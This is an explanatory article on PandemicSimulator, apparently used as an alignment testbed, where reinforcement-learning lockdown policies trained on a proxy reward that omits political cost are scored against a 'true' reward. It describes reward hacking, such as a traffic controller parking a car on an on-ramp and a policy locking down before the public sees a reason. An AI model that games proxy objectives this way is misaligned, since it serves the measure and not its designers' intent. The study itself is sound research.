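# PandemicSimulator as a test of proxy rewards for lockdown decisions

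## What the testbed is and the ideas it rests on

PandemicSimulator is a computer model of a small town in an epidemic, with a learning program acting as the town's government. At the end of each simulated day, the program receives the latest test results and hospital numbers, then raises or lowers the lockdown by one stage or leaves it unchanged. Stage 0 has no restrictions, and stage 4, the strictest, closes offices, schools, hair salons and most shops. The program also receives a daily reward, a single number that is higher when fewer people are infected and when restrictions are lighter. Over many simulated epidemics, it learns to set the stage to maximize its total reward.

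AI researchers and epidemiologists built the model in 2020 to search for better lockdown strategies. Since 2022, researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, have trained the program on the reward just described and then scored the result on a second reward that is not used in training. The second reward also counts health and the economy, but it subtracts a political penalty for restrictions that the public would find hard to accept. A program can therefore get an excellent first score and a poor second one, for instance because it locks the town down before residents can see a reason to accept it. The researchers want to know how far the two scores can diverge, and whether anyone could notice or prevent the divergence without access to the second score.

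### Learning by trial and error

The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves at a task by trying actions and receiving a number that grades the outcome. It requires an environment, observations, actions and rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the simulator, specifies these for lockdowns. The environment is the simulated town. The observations are daily summary counts from imperfect tests and the number of people in hospital. The true infection count stays hidden, and the visible numbers understate the epidemic and lag behind it. The action is the change of stage, and the reward is the daily grade.

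A policy is a rule that turns observations into actions. In this field, a lockdown order is an action, although people usually call it a policy in everyday speech. People can write a policy by hand, such as "go to stage 4 once ten people are infected, then reopen after 30 days". A learned policy is usually a neural network that takes in the observation and outputs a probability for each of the three possible actions.

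The reward on any one day is a bad guide to what to do that day. Closing the schools costs something at once, while the benefit, fewer people in hospital, turns up later. Reinforcement learning deals with this by grading a policy on its return, which adds up the rewards over the whole run and counts later ones somewhat less. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define the return of a policy π under a reward R in a form that comes to this:

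J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + … ]

R₀ is the reward on the first step, R₁ the reward on the second, and so on. E is the average over the simulation's random events, such as who meets whom and who falls seriously ill. Laidlaw and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99 for the pandemic town, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1, so the return is a weighted average of the reward per step.

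The return can also be written in a form that makes it easier to see what goes wrong. Let the policy's occupancy measure, μ(s, a), be the share of its time, discounted in the same way, that it spends in situation s taking action a. The return is then the sum of μ(s, a) · R(s, a) over all situations and actions. Large errors in the reward function can therefore have almost no effect on the return when they are confined to situations that a policy rarely reaches, but a large effect for a policy that spends much of its time there.

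Training tends to produce such policies if they earn high returns, because the learning algorithm runs the current policy through simulated epidemics and adjusts the network to make actions that lead to higher returns more likely. The algorithm uses R exactly as written, so anything the designer meant but left out has no influence on the result.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The "reward hypothesis" in Sutton and Barto's textbook holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start from this hypothesis in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, and add that people can rarely write that reward out in full. Designers instead write a proxy reward, a simpler score that stands in for the true reward, which measures what they care about.

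Part of the trouble is that the real goal can be hard to measure. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give the example of a recommender system meant to serve its users' well-being. Engineers can't easily measure well-being, so they optimise clicks or watch-time instead, and YouTube's emphasis on watch-time harmed user satisfaction. The other part is weighing different goals against each other, which may well be the larger part with epidemics. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (2025) notes that social losses and trade-offs in public health are inherently difficult to quantify, and uses a reward shaped by trial simulations and conversations with experts. Kompella and colleagues call their own reward's conversion of lockdown stages into economic cost arbitrary. Political cost looks even harder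 to quantify, because hospitals can count their patients every day but there is no comparable way to measure how much resentment a closed school causes.

Reward hacking happens when a policy gains proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward. The standard example comes from a traffic simulator. The designers want short commutes, and they reward the program, which controls a few of the cars, for high average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed means shorter commutes. But merging cars slow down highway traffic, so the program learns to stop its car on the on-ramp and keep it there. This raises the average speed, but the people stuck on the ramp never get to work.

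Reward hacking is hard to define exactly. It isn't enough to require that optimising the proxy made the true reward fall, since that would also happen if the proxy were the true reward with a minus sign in front, and nobody would describe that as hacking a reasonable proxy. It is also unclear how low the true reward has to fall, because a mediocre outcome is different from a hacked one. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues tried to establish which proxies are completely safe from hacking. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, the result was that only a proxy equal to the true reward up to scaling is safe.

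Laidlaw and colleagues avoid both problems with a base policy, a reference standard of acceptable behaviour. A score counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if a policy trained on that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, that is, if J(π, R) < J(π_base, R). For the pandemic town, their base policy imitates a mix of hand-written strategies and those of real governments. The definition seems to match practice, where a designer pictures normal behaviour, finds a score that tracks the goal there, and does not think much about other behaviour.

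Pan and colleagues use "reward hacking" more loosely, to mean gaming a misspecified reward, and look for cases where more capable programs score higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward than less capable ones. A large network might do worse on the true reward than a small one and still beat the base policy, which would count as a decline under the looser definition but not as hacking under the stricter one.

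### Three ways for a reward to be wrong

Pan and colleagues also sort flawed proxies by what is wrong with them, again with traffic as the example.

A misweighted proxy includes the right terms but gives them the wrong relative weights. Suppose the city wants to reduce commute times and also hard acceleration, because of the carbon emissions. A reward that includes both but gives acceleration too little weight will produce quick commutes with high emissions.

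In an ontological misspecification, the proxy uses a different quantity to represent the goal. Congestion, for example, could mean long commutes or low average speed. If the designer chooses speed, the car parks on the on-ramp.

A proxy reward has a misspecified scope when it measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. For example, if a city tracks speeds only on its highways because monitoring every road is too expensive, a program can clear the highways by pushing the jam into side streets.

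For the lockdown task they wrote two proxies. One gives too little weight to health, which is clearly misweighting. The other leaves out political cost entirely, and they class it as ontological. That label is slightly awkward, since a missing term could equally be described as a term with a weight of zero, but their definition of misweighting requires the proxy and the true reward to cover the same concerns, and here they don't. Tuning the existing weights can't repair this second proxy; someone has to realise that political cost is missing. Laidlaw and colleagues used the second proxy in their own experiments.

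### The simulated epidemic

The disease in PandemicSimulator follows a modified version of SEIR, a standard epidemiological model that divides people into four groups: susceptible (can still catch the disease), exposed (have caught it but cannot yet pass it on), infected (can pass it on) and recovered. *Agent-Based Markov Modeling for Improved COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Capobianco, Kompella and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the original paper, shows that the simulator also has separate states for infections with and without symptoms, for critically ill people with and without hospital care, and for the dead.

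Once exposed, a person moves through these states according to preset probabilities, some of which depend on age and health. The step from susceptible to exposed depends on whom the person meets. Every hour the simulator draws contacts among the people who are in the same place. Each infected person k has an individual spread rate aₖ, the chance of passing the disease on in one contact, so a susceptible person escapes that contact unharmed with probability 1 − aₖ. The chance of catching the disease on a given day is

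P = 1 − ∏ (1 − aₖ)

where the product runs over all infected contacts in all 24 hours. Take a spread rate of 2 percent, which is close to the average in the journal version. Someone who has contact with one infected colleague in each of eight working hours then has about a 15 percent chance of catching the disease that day. Lockdown stages act on this formula directly, because masks lower the spread rates while distancing and closures remove contacts from the product.

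Many epidemic models don't represent individuals. A compartmental model tracks only how many people are in each group, such as susceptible or infected. It treats everyone in a group as identical, and in its simplest form it makes new infections proportional to the number of susceptible people times the infected share of the population. Such models need little computation, and epidemiologists have relied on them for decades. Other researchers had already applied reinforcement learning to them in 2020. Capobianco and colleagues cite one experiment in which reinforcement learning produced a joint strategy for 11 closely linked districts in Great Britain.

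PandemicSimulator is an agent-based model, which means it tracks each resident separately, with an age, a household, a workplace or school, and a daily routine. ("Agent" here means a simulated resident, though in reinforcement learning it usually means the learning program.) To represent a school closure in a compartmental model, the modeller has to estimate how far the average contact rate will fall. In an agent-based model, closing the school removes the contacts there, and the simulation calculates the effect on the epidemic from where people go instead. Kompella and colleagues found, for instance, that stage 4 breaks the town's contact network into many more disconnected pieces than any milder stage does.

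The modellers had to guess some of the numbers this detail requires. Kompella and colleagues warn that the simulator's free parameters can change its behaviour dramatically, and that nobody should use it to inform real decisions without calibrating it to the community in question. This is less of a problem for a test of reward hacking, because the experimenter compares two scores for the same policy in the same town, and the gap between them is real within the simulation whether or not the town resembles any actual place. The warning still applies in full to anyone who wants to draw lessons about lockdowns.

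### From epidemiology to alignment

The idea for the simulator came out of meetings in the spring of 2020. Peter Stone, who works at both Sony AI and the University of Texas at Austin, writes in Sony AI's *The Challenge to Create a Pandemic Simulator* (2021) that he sat in on the university's COVID-19 Modeling Consortium, led by the epidemiologist Lauren Meyers, and came to see lockdown as a problem of sequential decisions. Varun Kompella and Roberto Capobianco led the work, and the first paper appeared that November. The journal version of August 2021 added bars and restaurants, a calibration against Swedish hospital data, and a method for estimating which residents are infected. In 2022 Pan and colleagues turned the simulator into a test of reward hacking, alongside a traffic simulator, an insulin-dosing simulator and an Atari game. Laidlaw and colleagues then used it to test their definition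 of reward hacking and a training method based on it. In 2025 Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used it to test a way of repairing a faulty proxy with human preferences. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained policies to perform well under the worst reward compatible with a given proxy. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) uses the town and Pan and colleagues' reward as an ordinary control problem and does not study hacking. Most recently, in September 2026, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, had language models propose the components of a lockdown reward, then learned the weights from preferences between imagined outcomes, without running the simulator.

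### Why it helps to know the true reward

Outside a simulation, the true reward is usually missing. Pan and colleagues note that in traffic control or a pandemic response it may be available only sporadically, or never. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sensibly advises practitioners to log real task metrics separately from the training reward, but a government that logged infections, unemployment and protests would still have no agreed way to combine them into a single score.

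In the testbed, the experimenters write both the proxy reward and the true reward, so they can compute both for every policy and measure the damage. This measurement is only as good as the true reward they wrote, and they stipulated its political-cost term, which nobody has measured in a population. If we accept that reward, we can compare a proxy-trained policy with two others. The first is the base policy, and if the proxy-trained policy scores below it on the true reward, training on the proxy did harm. Laidlaw and colleagues train the second directly on the true reward, which no real designer could do, to estimate how much improvement was possible.

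A known true reward can also stand in for human judges. Methods that learn from preferences need someone to compare pairs of simulated epidemics and pick the better one in each, possibly thousands of times. In some of their 2026 experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the true reward to make these choices, with a built-in error rate that is highest when the two outcomes are nearly equal. They can then check how closely the learned reward's ranking of outcomes matches the true reward's.

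## Setting up the simulated town and its lockdown stages

Kompella and colleagues ran most of their experiments in a town of 1,000 residents. It has 300 homes, five offices, one school, four grocery stores, four other shops, four hair salons, a hospital with places for ten critically ill patients, and a cemetery. The journal version by Capobianco and colleagues adds two bars and two restaurants and lowers the rate at which the disease spreads, so anyone comparing results needs to know which version produced them.

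### One simulated day

The simulator creates the residents before the epidemic starts. It draws their ages from the US age distribution, marks some of them at random as high-risk, and sorts everyone into minors, working adults and retirees. About 15 percent of households contain only retirees, and every other household has at least one working adult.

Minors attend school for eight hours a day, five days a week, and working adults go to an assigned workplace. Adults and retirees visit a grocery store and another shop once a week, and a hair salon once a month. Each household also hosts a five-hour party once a month that anyone can attend. These parties represent concerts, sports events and all other gatherings.

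The simulator runs in one-hour steps, and residents can change location at every step. It then draws the hour's contacts at random among the people in each location. Each type of location has three contact rates: between workers, between workers and visitors, and between visitors. A rate is the fraction of the people present whom someone can expect to meet in an hour. In a grocery store, the rate is 0.25 between workers and visitors and 0.3 between visitors, so a shopper in a full store, with five workers and 30 shoppers, meets one or two workers and about nine other shoppers an hour. The rate between office workers is only 0.1, but a full office has 200 of them, so each meets about 20 colleagues an hour.

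At the end of each simulated day, the simulator uses these contacts to determine who has caught the disease and updates the condition of people who already have it. Residents who become critically ill go to the hospital if it has a free place, and they are much more likely to die if it doesn't. For adults aged 18 to 49, Kompella and colleagues set the share of hospital patients who die at about 3 percent. The corresponding death parameter for people who need hospital care and can't get it is 0.23.

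The simulator then tests some of the residents and reports the results to the government, which chooses the lockdown stage for the next day. The government doesn't act until at least five people are infected. In the original experiments, a run lasts 120 days, after which the town returns to its initial state. The simulation has no vaccine, and survival rates don't improve as doctors gain experience.

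### The chance of catching the disease

The simulator draws each resident's spread rate aₖ in the infection formula, P = 1 − ∏ (1 − aₖ), from a truncated normal distribution. In the original version, this distribution has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01.

Suppose a resident has five infectious contacts in a day, each with a spread rate of 0.03. The chance of infection is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 percent.

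Now suppose the government requires masks and better hygiene, and imposes 30 percent distancing. Masks multiply the spread rate by 0.6, and hygiene multiplies it by 0.8. Kompella and colleagues don't state how these multipliers combine, but if both apply in full, the spread rate falls to 0.03 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.0144. A distancing value β multiplies every location's contact rates by 1 − β, so the five contacts become 3.5 on average. The chance of infection is then about 1 − 0.9856^3.5, or 5 percent, roughly a third of what it was. If hygiene added nothing to the effect of masks, the chance would be 6 percent, so the uncertainty about how they combine makes little difference here.

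This calculation assumes that everyone obeys the rules, but in the simulator each resident has a 99 percent chance of following them in any given hour. If lapses are independent, about one resident in five breaks the rules at some point during a day, usually for just one hour.

### The five stages

The simulator can impose each restriction separately, but the learning program can only move between five fixed bundles, which resemble those that real cities used. These are the bundles in the original version:

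| Stage | Stay home after a positive test; better hygiene | Masks | Cut in contact rates | Largest gathering (high-risk people) | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | None | No limit | Nothing |
| 1 | Yes | No | None | 50 (25) | Nothing |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 30% | 25 (10) | School, hair salons |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 50% | None allowed | School, hair salons |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | 70% | None allowed | School, hair salons, offices, shops other than grocery stores |

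In the journal version, bars and restaurants also close at stages 3 and 4.

The steps between stages are uneven. Stage 2 closes the school, stage 3 closes nothing further in the original version, and stage 4 closes every office. This matches the contact network, which breaks up at stage 4. Kompella and colleagues found only small weekday differences between the milder stages. The network also breaks up on weekends, when the offices and the school are empty.

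To check that the stages work as intended, the researchers held the town at each one in 30 runs with different random seeds, after a short initial period at stage 0. Stricter stages produced lower infection peaks, fewer critical cases and fewer deaths.

A learned policy needs at least four daily decisions to get from stage 0 to stage 4, while some hand-written policies jump there directly. A learned policy must therefore start raising the stage several days before strict measures are needed.

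### What the government sees

The government sees the current stage and a daily summary of test results, which counts people as infected, critically ill, recovered, dead or none of these. Each day the simulator tests 2 percent of people without symptoms, 30 percent of people with symptoms, and everyone who is critically ill. Tests miss 1 percent of infections and give false positives for 0.1 percent of healthy people. The simulator has no other illnesses that could be mistaken for COVID-19, and it counts every critically ill or dead person as a positive case.

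The tests are therefore very accurate, and most of the uncertainty comes from who gets tested. In Kompella and colleagues' tables, 43 percent of infected people never develop symptoms but can infect others for about six days. The simulator tests people without symptoms at a rate of 2 percent a day, so it has only about a 12 percent chance of testing one of them during those six days, compared with about 76 percent for someone who has symptoms for four days. By these figures, testing finds roughly half of all infections.

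Hospital numbers are more complete, but admissions lag infections by about 11 days. In the same tables, symptoms begin on average about five days after infection, and patients who need hospital care are admitted about six days after that.

In a run without restrictions by Kompella and colleagues, everyone in the town catches the disease, and infections peak around day 25. The number of critically ill people rises well above the hospital's ten places. The epidemic appears smaller and later in the test results the government sees.

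Pan and colleagues later varied the random testing rate to give the learning program better or worse information about the epidemic. But from stage 1 upwards, residents who test positive are supposed to stay home, so more testing also slows the spread of the disease. Raising the testing rate therefore changes both the program's information and the problem it has to solve.

The simulator can also trace contacts. It records who met whom over the past few days, and when someone tests positive, the government can test or quarantine that person's recent contacts. Kompella and colleagues found that tracing helped most with frequent testing and long contact records. Capobianco and colleagues report that tracing over five or ten days with 2 percent random testing kept deaths and critical cases about as low as shorter tracing with 30 percent testing. The original paper also includes runs in which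 everyone is tested every day and all positive cases are isolated. This often ended the epidemic, but missed infections sometimes let the disease keep spreading slowly. The learning program does not control testing or tracing.

### Where the settings come from

The settings range from published medical estimates to plain guesses. Kompella and colleagues give a source for most of them:

| Setting | Value | Basis |
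|---|---|---|
| Hospital places | 10 per 1,000 residents | French Red Cross guidance on hospital beds |
| Number and size of other locations | As listed above | Best guess |
| Contact rates | Three for each type of location | Best guess |
| Testing and error rates | 2% random testing; others as above | Best guess |
| Effect of masks on spread rate | × 0.6 | Web article on face coverings |
| Effect of hygiene on spread rate | × 0.8 | Best guess |
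| Compliance | 99% in each hour | None given |
| Time from infection to becoming infectious | 1.9 to 3.9 days | Published study |
| Share of infected people with symptoms | 57% | Published study |
| Recovery time in hospital | About 11 days | Hospital records from Austin, Texas |
| Average spread rate | 0.03 | Rough fit to Sweden |

The figures for the course of the disease have the best support. In addition to those in the table, the modellers adjusted published estimates to set the risk of needing hospital care, which rises from less than 0.1 percent of symptomatic cases among children to about 26 percent among people over 65. The time from hospital admission to death comes from the Austin records.

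The simulator's hospital capacity of ten intensive care beds is based on French guidance of 8 to 11 beds per 1,000 people, but that guidance covers hospital beds in general. The town is therefore probably better equipped for critically ill patients than a real town of its size.

Kompella and colleagues set the spread rate by trying values between 0.01 and 0.03 and comparing how long simulated deaths took to peak with the roughly 30 days they took in Sweden. They chose Sweden because it had the fewest restrictions during the first wave, so its epidemic came closest to running its natural course. The best value was 0.03, the highest they tried, so a higher value might have fitted better.

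Capobianco and colleagues repeated the fit with hospital admissions, which depend less on how many people a country tests. They adjusted the spread rate and the distancing value together until admissions peaked after about ten weeks, as in Sweden, which gave a spread rate of 0.0206 and almost no distancing. The new spread rate lowers the chance of infection from five infectious contacts from 14 percent to about 10 percent. The journal version still reports that infections peak around day 25 in the run without restrictions. That is hard to reconcile with a hospital peak at ten weeks, since the delay between infection and admission is only about 11 days.

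The journal version also keeps the contact rates for the original locations, but describes them as "verified through calibration" instead of as a best guess. That seems too strong, because the fit adjusted two numbers to match one curve, and the table contains about 30 contact rates. The chance of infection depends roughly on the number of contacts multiplied by the spread rate, so a town with twice as many contacts and half the spread rate would have fitted Sweden about as well. How contacts are split between locations matters more for lockdowns, and the Swedish curve contains little information about that. If the modellers gave the school too many contacts relative to the offices, closing the school will look more effective than it is, even if the town as a whole matches Sweden well.

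Pan and colleagues write that the population and the infection dynamics, including the testing rate and the infection rate, are based on data from Austin. But in the simulator's own tables, only the hospital recovery time and the time to death come from Austin. Either Pan and colleagues replaced the original values or their description is imprecise. The discrepancy doesn't affect a comparison of two rewards within their town, but anyone trying to reproduce their numbers should check the settings in their code.

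### How much the settings matter

The modellers tested three settings, changing one at a time and running the simulation 30 times for each value. Raising the average spread rate from 0.01 to 0.03 increased the share of the town infected at the peak from roughly 20 percent to 40 percent, according to the journal version's plots. The peak also came earlier, and deaths rose in proportion to the spread rate.

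Cutting all contact rates by 60 percent lowered the infection peak from roughly 35 percent of the town to 20 percent. Deaths did not fall linearly with contact rates. Kompella and colleagues attribute this to the size of the town, where almost everyone has met someone who has met an infected person. Moderate cuts leave most of these links in place.

Limits on gatherings did much less. The peak stayed between roughly 30 and 34 percent of the town whether the modellers allowed parties of any size, capped them at five people or banned them. Residents who skipped a party still met one another at work, at school and in shops. The modellers suggest that banning gatherings may achieve little unless the government also reduces contacts elsewhere. The simulated result depends on the modellers' guesses about how often people hold parties and how many people they meet there.

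These tests did not cover compliance, the accuracy of testing or the course of the disease. They also changed contact rates everywhere by the same factor, so they don't show what would happen if the rates were wrong in only one type of location. A study of reward hacking could usefully repeat the main comparison under several settings, particularly with different delays between infection and hospital admission. The longer this delay, the more a policy gains by acting before the hospital fills up.

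Kompella and colleagues also tried a town of 10,000 people, with 100 hospital places. In what they call informal experiments, the results were generally consistent with those from the small town when the other settings were the same or in proportion. But the large town had only three schools, each the same size as the small town's single school, so it had less than a third as many school places per resident. The journal version corrects this by using ten schools. It also warns that a realistic larger town would need connections between particular locations, which the simulator doesn't represent. For example, residents of a real city mostly use the schools and shops in their own district, which can slow the spread of a disease between districts.

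The small town runs faster. On one core of a desktop processor, a simulated hour takes about 25 milliseconds with 1,000 residents, so a 120-day epidemic takes a little over a minute. With 10,000 residents, an hour takes 500 milliseconds and the same epidemic takes 24 minutes. Training a policy in the small town took about four hours in the original experiments and ten hours in the journal version. If the simulation accounts for most of that time, training in the larger town would take between three and eight days.

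## Writing the true reward and the proxies

The simulator works out the consequences of each lockdown decision, but someone has to set how much each consequence counts. In 2020, Kompella and colleagues wanted to keep the number of critically ill people within the hospital's capacity and to restrict the economy as little as possible. The alignment researchers who later used the simulator changed the health part of the reward and added political cost, which they deliberately left out of the proxy.

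### The 2020 reward as a list of prices

The original reward for one day is

r = −0.4 × max((n − C) / C, 0) − 0.1 × (stage^1.5 / 8) − 0.02 × |change of stage|

Here n is the number of people in critical condition and C is the hospital capacity, which is 10 in the standard town. The "max" makes the health part zero unless n is larger than C. The 8 is 4^1.5, so the fraction in the economic part runs from 0 with no restrictions to 1 at stage 4. All three parts are penalties, so the best possible reward is 0. The government gets it on any day when the town is fully open, the stage hasn't changed and every patient has a hospital place.

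Since C is 10, each patient over capacity costs 0.4 ÷ 10 = 0.04 a day. Lockdown stages and patients then have prices in the same unit:

| Stage | Cost per day | Extra cost over the stage below | Same cost in patients over capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.030 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.035 | 2.5 |

A day of full lockdown (stage 4) carries the same penalty as having 2.5 patients over capacity for a day. Compared with an open town, a day at stage 4 is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents at least 2.5 patient-days of overflow. It actually has to prevent slightly more, because the lockdown comes first and the discount factor of 0.99 reduces later penalties. If the patients would have arrived 11 days later, the threshold is about 2.8.

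The exponent of 1.5 makes each step up in stage add a larger penalty than the one before, which favours steady, moderate restrictions. Ten days at stage 2 give a total penalty of 0.35. Five days at stage 0 and five at stage 4 have the same average stage but give a total of 0.50, not counting any penalty for switching.

These prices do not follow what the stages actually close. Closing the school and the hair salons at stage 2 adds 0.023 a day. Stage 3 closes nothing further in the original version, yet it adds 0.030, and closing every office and most of the shops at stage 4 adds just 0.035. Kompella and colleagues say that real policymakers would substitute the actual economic costs of each stage. (They also describe their mapping from stages to costs as linear, although the exponent bends it.)

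The last term of the formula subtracts 0.02 for each stage the government moves up or down. Going from stage 0 to stage 4 and back loses 0.16, about as much as a day and a half of full lockdown. The penalty is just large enough to make switching between stages 3 and 4 every day score worse than staying at stage 4. Switching loses an average of 0.0825 a day for the restrictions and 0.02 for the moves, a total of 0.1025, while staying loses 0.1. Kompella and colleagues call this term a shaping reward, meaning a small extra term that steers learning. It also affects which plan scores best, so two results are comparable only if both include it or both leave it out.

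The health part divides by capacity, so the penalty for each patient over capacity adjusts to the size of the town. With 10,000 residents and 100 places, that penalty is 0.004 a day, and a day of full lockdown carries the same penalty as 25 patients over capacity.

### What costs nothing

The 2020 reward does not penalize infections themselves. The health penalty is zero as long as no more than ten people are in critical condition, even if hundreds of residents are ill at home. The economic part depends only on the stage, so it includes no lost output when a third of the town's workers are sick.

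The reward doesn't directly penalise deaths either, though it does penalise hospital overflow, and patients who can't get a hospital place are much more likely to die. A town with ten critically ill patients every day for four months and a town with two both have a health penalty of zero, because neither exceeds capacity. At the same fatality rate, the first town has five times as many hospital deaths. Once the hospital is over capacity, a death even improves the reward, because the patient is no longer in critical condition, which lowers n by one and ends a daily penalty of 0.04.

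The first ten patients therefore cost nothing and the eleventh costs 0.04 a day. A government with perfect information could get the most out of this reward by running the hospital almost full and keeping the town as open as that allows. The simulated government has poor information, and patients arrive long after the decisions that could have kept them healthy, so it needs some margin. Still, it gains nothing by keeping the hospital emptier than the margin requires. (The alignment testbed seems to differ here, in a way that affects how early a policy locks down.)

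### The testbed's four terms

Liu and colleagues give the most explicit list of weights, in the caption to their main results. Written as a daily cost, their true reward is

cost = 10 × infection + 10 × political + 0.1 × stage + 0.01 × changes

The proxy is the same formula without the political term. Their names for the last two terms are "lower stage" and "smooth changes".

Pan and colleagues, who built the testbed, give a slightly different description, in which the proxy is a linear combination of the number of infections and the severity of social distancing, and the true reward adds political cost. They do not mention stage changes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they use the same configuration as the earlier papers, and that the proxy captures "epidemiological and economic outcomes". The penalty for stage changes may have been too small for either group to mention. If it still counts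 stages, a weight of 0.01 would make it half as large as in 2020, and the policy that switches daily between stages 3 and 4 would then do slightly better than one that stays at stage 4.

It is harder to tell what "infection" counts, and the effect of its weight of 10 depends on the answer. If it is the share of the town currently infected, each infected person lowers the reward by 0.01 a day. If it is the overflow fraction from the 2020 formula, each patient over capacity lowers the reward by 1 a day, as much as ten days of full lockdown would. If it is the share of the town in critical condition, each critically ill patient lowers the reward by 0.01 a day, whether or not the hospital has room.

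A training setting listed by Laidlaw and colleagues helps to choose between these. For the pandemic town, they put the standard deviation of the daily proxy reward under their base policy at 0.08. If the health term were the overflow fraction, a single patient over capacity on one day in a hundred would produce more variation than that. If it were the infected share, the number of infected residents could hardly vary by more than about eight, which seems far too steady for strategies that let the disease return in waves. The share in critical condition fits easily, since going from an empty hospital to a full one changes the reward by 0.1. Pan and colleagues also use intensive-care numbers as their measure of public health when they plot their policies' behaviour. So the health term probably counts critically ill patients, despite its name. This is inferred from the size of the numbers, so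 anyone reproducing the experiments should confirm it in the released code.

If it is right, ten patients in a ten-place hospital lower the reward by 0.1 a day, as much as a full lockdown does, whereas in 2020 they did not lower it at all. (The effect would be stronger if the term counted all infections.) The testbed's proxy thus rewards a policy for keeping the hospital nearly empty, and because patients arrive so long after infection, the policy can do that only by restricting contacts early. But the public has least reason to accept restrictions when the hospital is almost empty. The health term therefore favors early restrictions while the political term discourages them, and the proxy contains only the health term.

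### What the political term measures

The papers mostly describe political cost in words, and their descriptions differ. Pan and colleagues describe a government that imposes strict rules while public signs of infection, such as intensive-care use, are low. They write that restrictions without clear signs of infection "may foment public unrest". Laidlaw and colleagues refer to the political cost of "certain decisions", and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues refer to that of aggressive lockdown regulations.

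The terms that a proxy omits could be quite different from one another. For example, a penalty that applies whenever the government uses strict stages would depend only on the stage, just as the economic cost does. A designer who forgot this penalty could make up for most of the omission by raising the weight on the stage, so the proxy would in effect be a misweighted one.

Pan and colleagues' political penalty depends on the combination of stage and hospital numbers. In the proxy, moving the town from stage 0 to stage 4 for a day lowers the reward by 0.1 (if the stage term still runs from 0 to 1), however many people are in hospital. In the true reward, the same move lowers the reward by 0.1 when the hospital is visibly full and by 0.1 plus the political penalty when it is empty. Raising the weight on the stage increases both reductions by the same amount, and raising the weight on infections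 changes neither. No choice of weights can therefore reproduce a penalty that depends on stage and hospital numbers together, which supports Pan and colleagues' decision to class the omission as ontological.

The size of the term is also uncertain. It has the same weight as the health term, 10, but readers can't tell how much political harm matters without a formula for the quantity that weight multiplies. If that quantity could reach 1, a single day of badly timed lockdown would be penalized as much as a hundred days of well-timed lockdown. If it is as small as the share of critically ill people usually is, a badly timed day and a well-timed day would be penalized about equally. The term needs a formula and a few worked examples of the penalty, like those in the table above.

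In one respect the testbed is unusually clean. Since Liu and colleagues' proxy and true reward are identical apart from the political term, the gap between a policy's two scores is exactly its political cost:

J(π, R_proxy) − J(π, R_true) = 10 × (average political cost under π)

A proxy-trained policy therefore scores below the base policy on the true reward exactly when 10 times its extra political cost exceeds its gain in proxy reward. By construction, the political term accounts for all of this loss.

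### The two proxies that Pan and colleagues tested

Pan and colleagues wrote two proxies for the lockdown task. The misweighted proxy includes political cost but gives illness too little weight, though they don't state by how much. The other omits political cost and leaves the other terms unchanged. In their experiments, only the proxy without political cost made the true reward fall.

Both proxies lower or remove a penalty, so the proxy reward on any given day is at least as high as the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call such a proxy overly optimistic, and they argue that most known cases of reward hacking involve optimistic proxies. An optimistic proxy makes some bad outcomes look acceptable, and a learning program will find those outcomes if they reduce other penalties. A pessimistic proxy, such as one that penalizes every lockdown stage too heavily, makes some good outcomes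 look bad. The program then avoids them, and the result is mainly missed opportunity. A pessimistic proxy can still do serious harm, because a program penalized too heavily for lockdowns will let the hospital overflow. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried their repair method on proxies that are not optimistic, in the pandemic town as well as the other environments.

Several other natural proxies are untested in these papers. Removing the hospital term from the 2020 reward would have a predictable result. Only the penalties for restrictions and for changing them would remain, so the best policy would be to stay at stage 0 forever. Removing the penalty for stage changes would be more interesting. The penalty for the restrictions themselves would stay the same, so the damage would show up only in how often the rules change, which a real population might find very hard to live with.

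The third category in Pan and colleagues' scheme, misspecified scope, has no lockdown example. A proxy that counted only infections confirmed by a test would be one. Under the simulator's parameters, testing finds roughly half of all infections. The program doesn't control the testing rate, so it couldn't hide infections by testing less, but it would underestimate the harm from an outbreak. A proxy that stopped counting after 30 days would also qualify, and it would probably do more damage, because most of a lockdown's benefit comes later than the harm it does.

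### Two plans compared

Using the 2020 weights, we can work out by hand how a missing reward term can change which of two plans for the standard town is better.

Under Plan A, the government moves to stage 2 while the hospital is still almost empty, stays there for 30 days and then reopens. The hospital never exceeds its capacity.

In plan B, the government waits until the epidemic is obvious. It then moves to stage 4 for 20 days, and for 10 of those days the hospital is five patients over capacity.

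| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions | 30 × 0.035 = 1.06 | 20 × 0.1 = 2.00 |
| Patients over capacity | 0 | 5 × 10 × 0.04 = 2.00 |
| Stage changes | 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 | 8 × 0.02 = 0.16 |
| Total cost | 1.14 | 4.16 |

Plan A is better by 3.02 in total, and better on every line of the table. The table ignores discounting and the days a learned policy would spend at intermediate stages on the way up and down, but including them would not close a gap this large.

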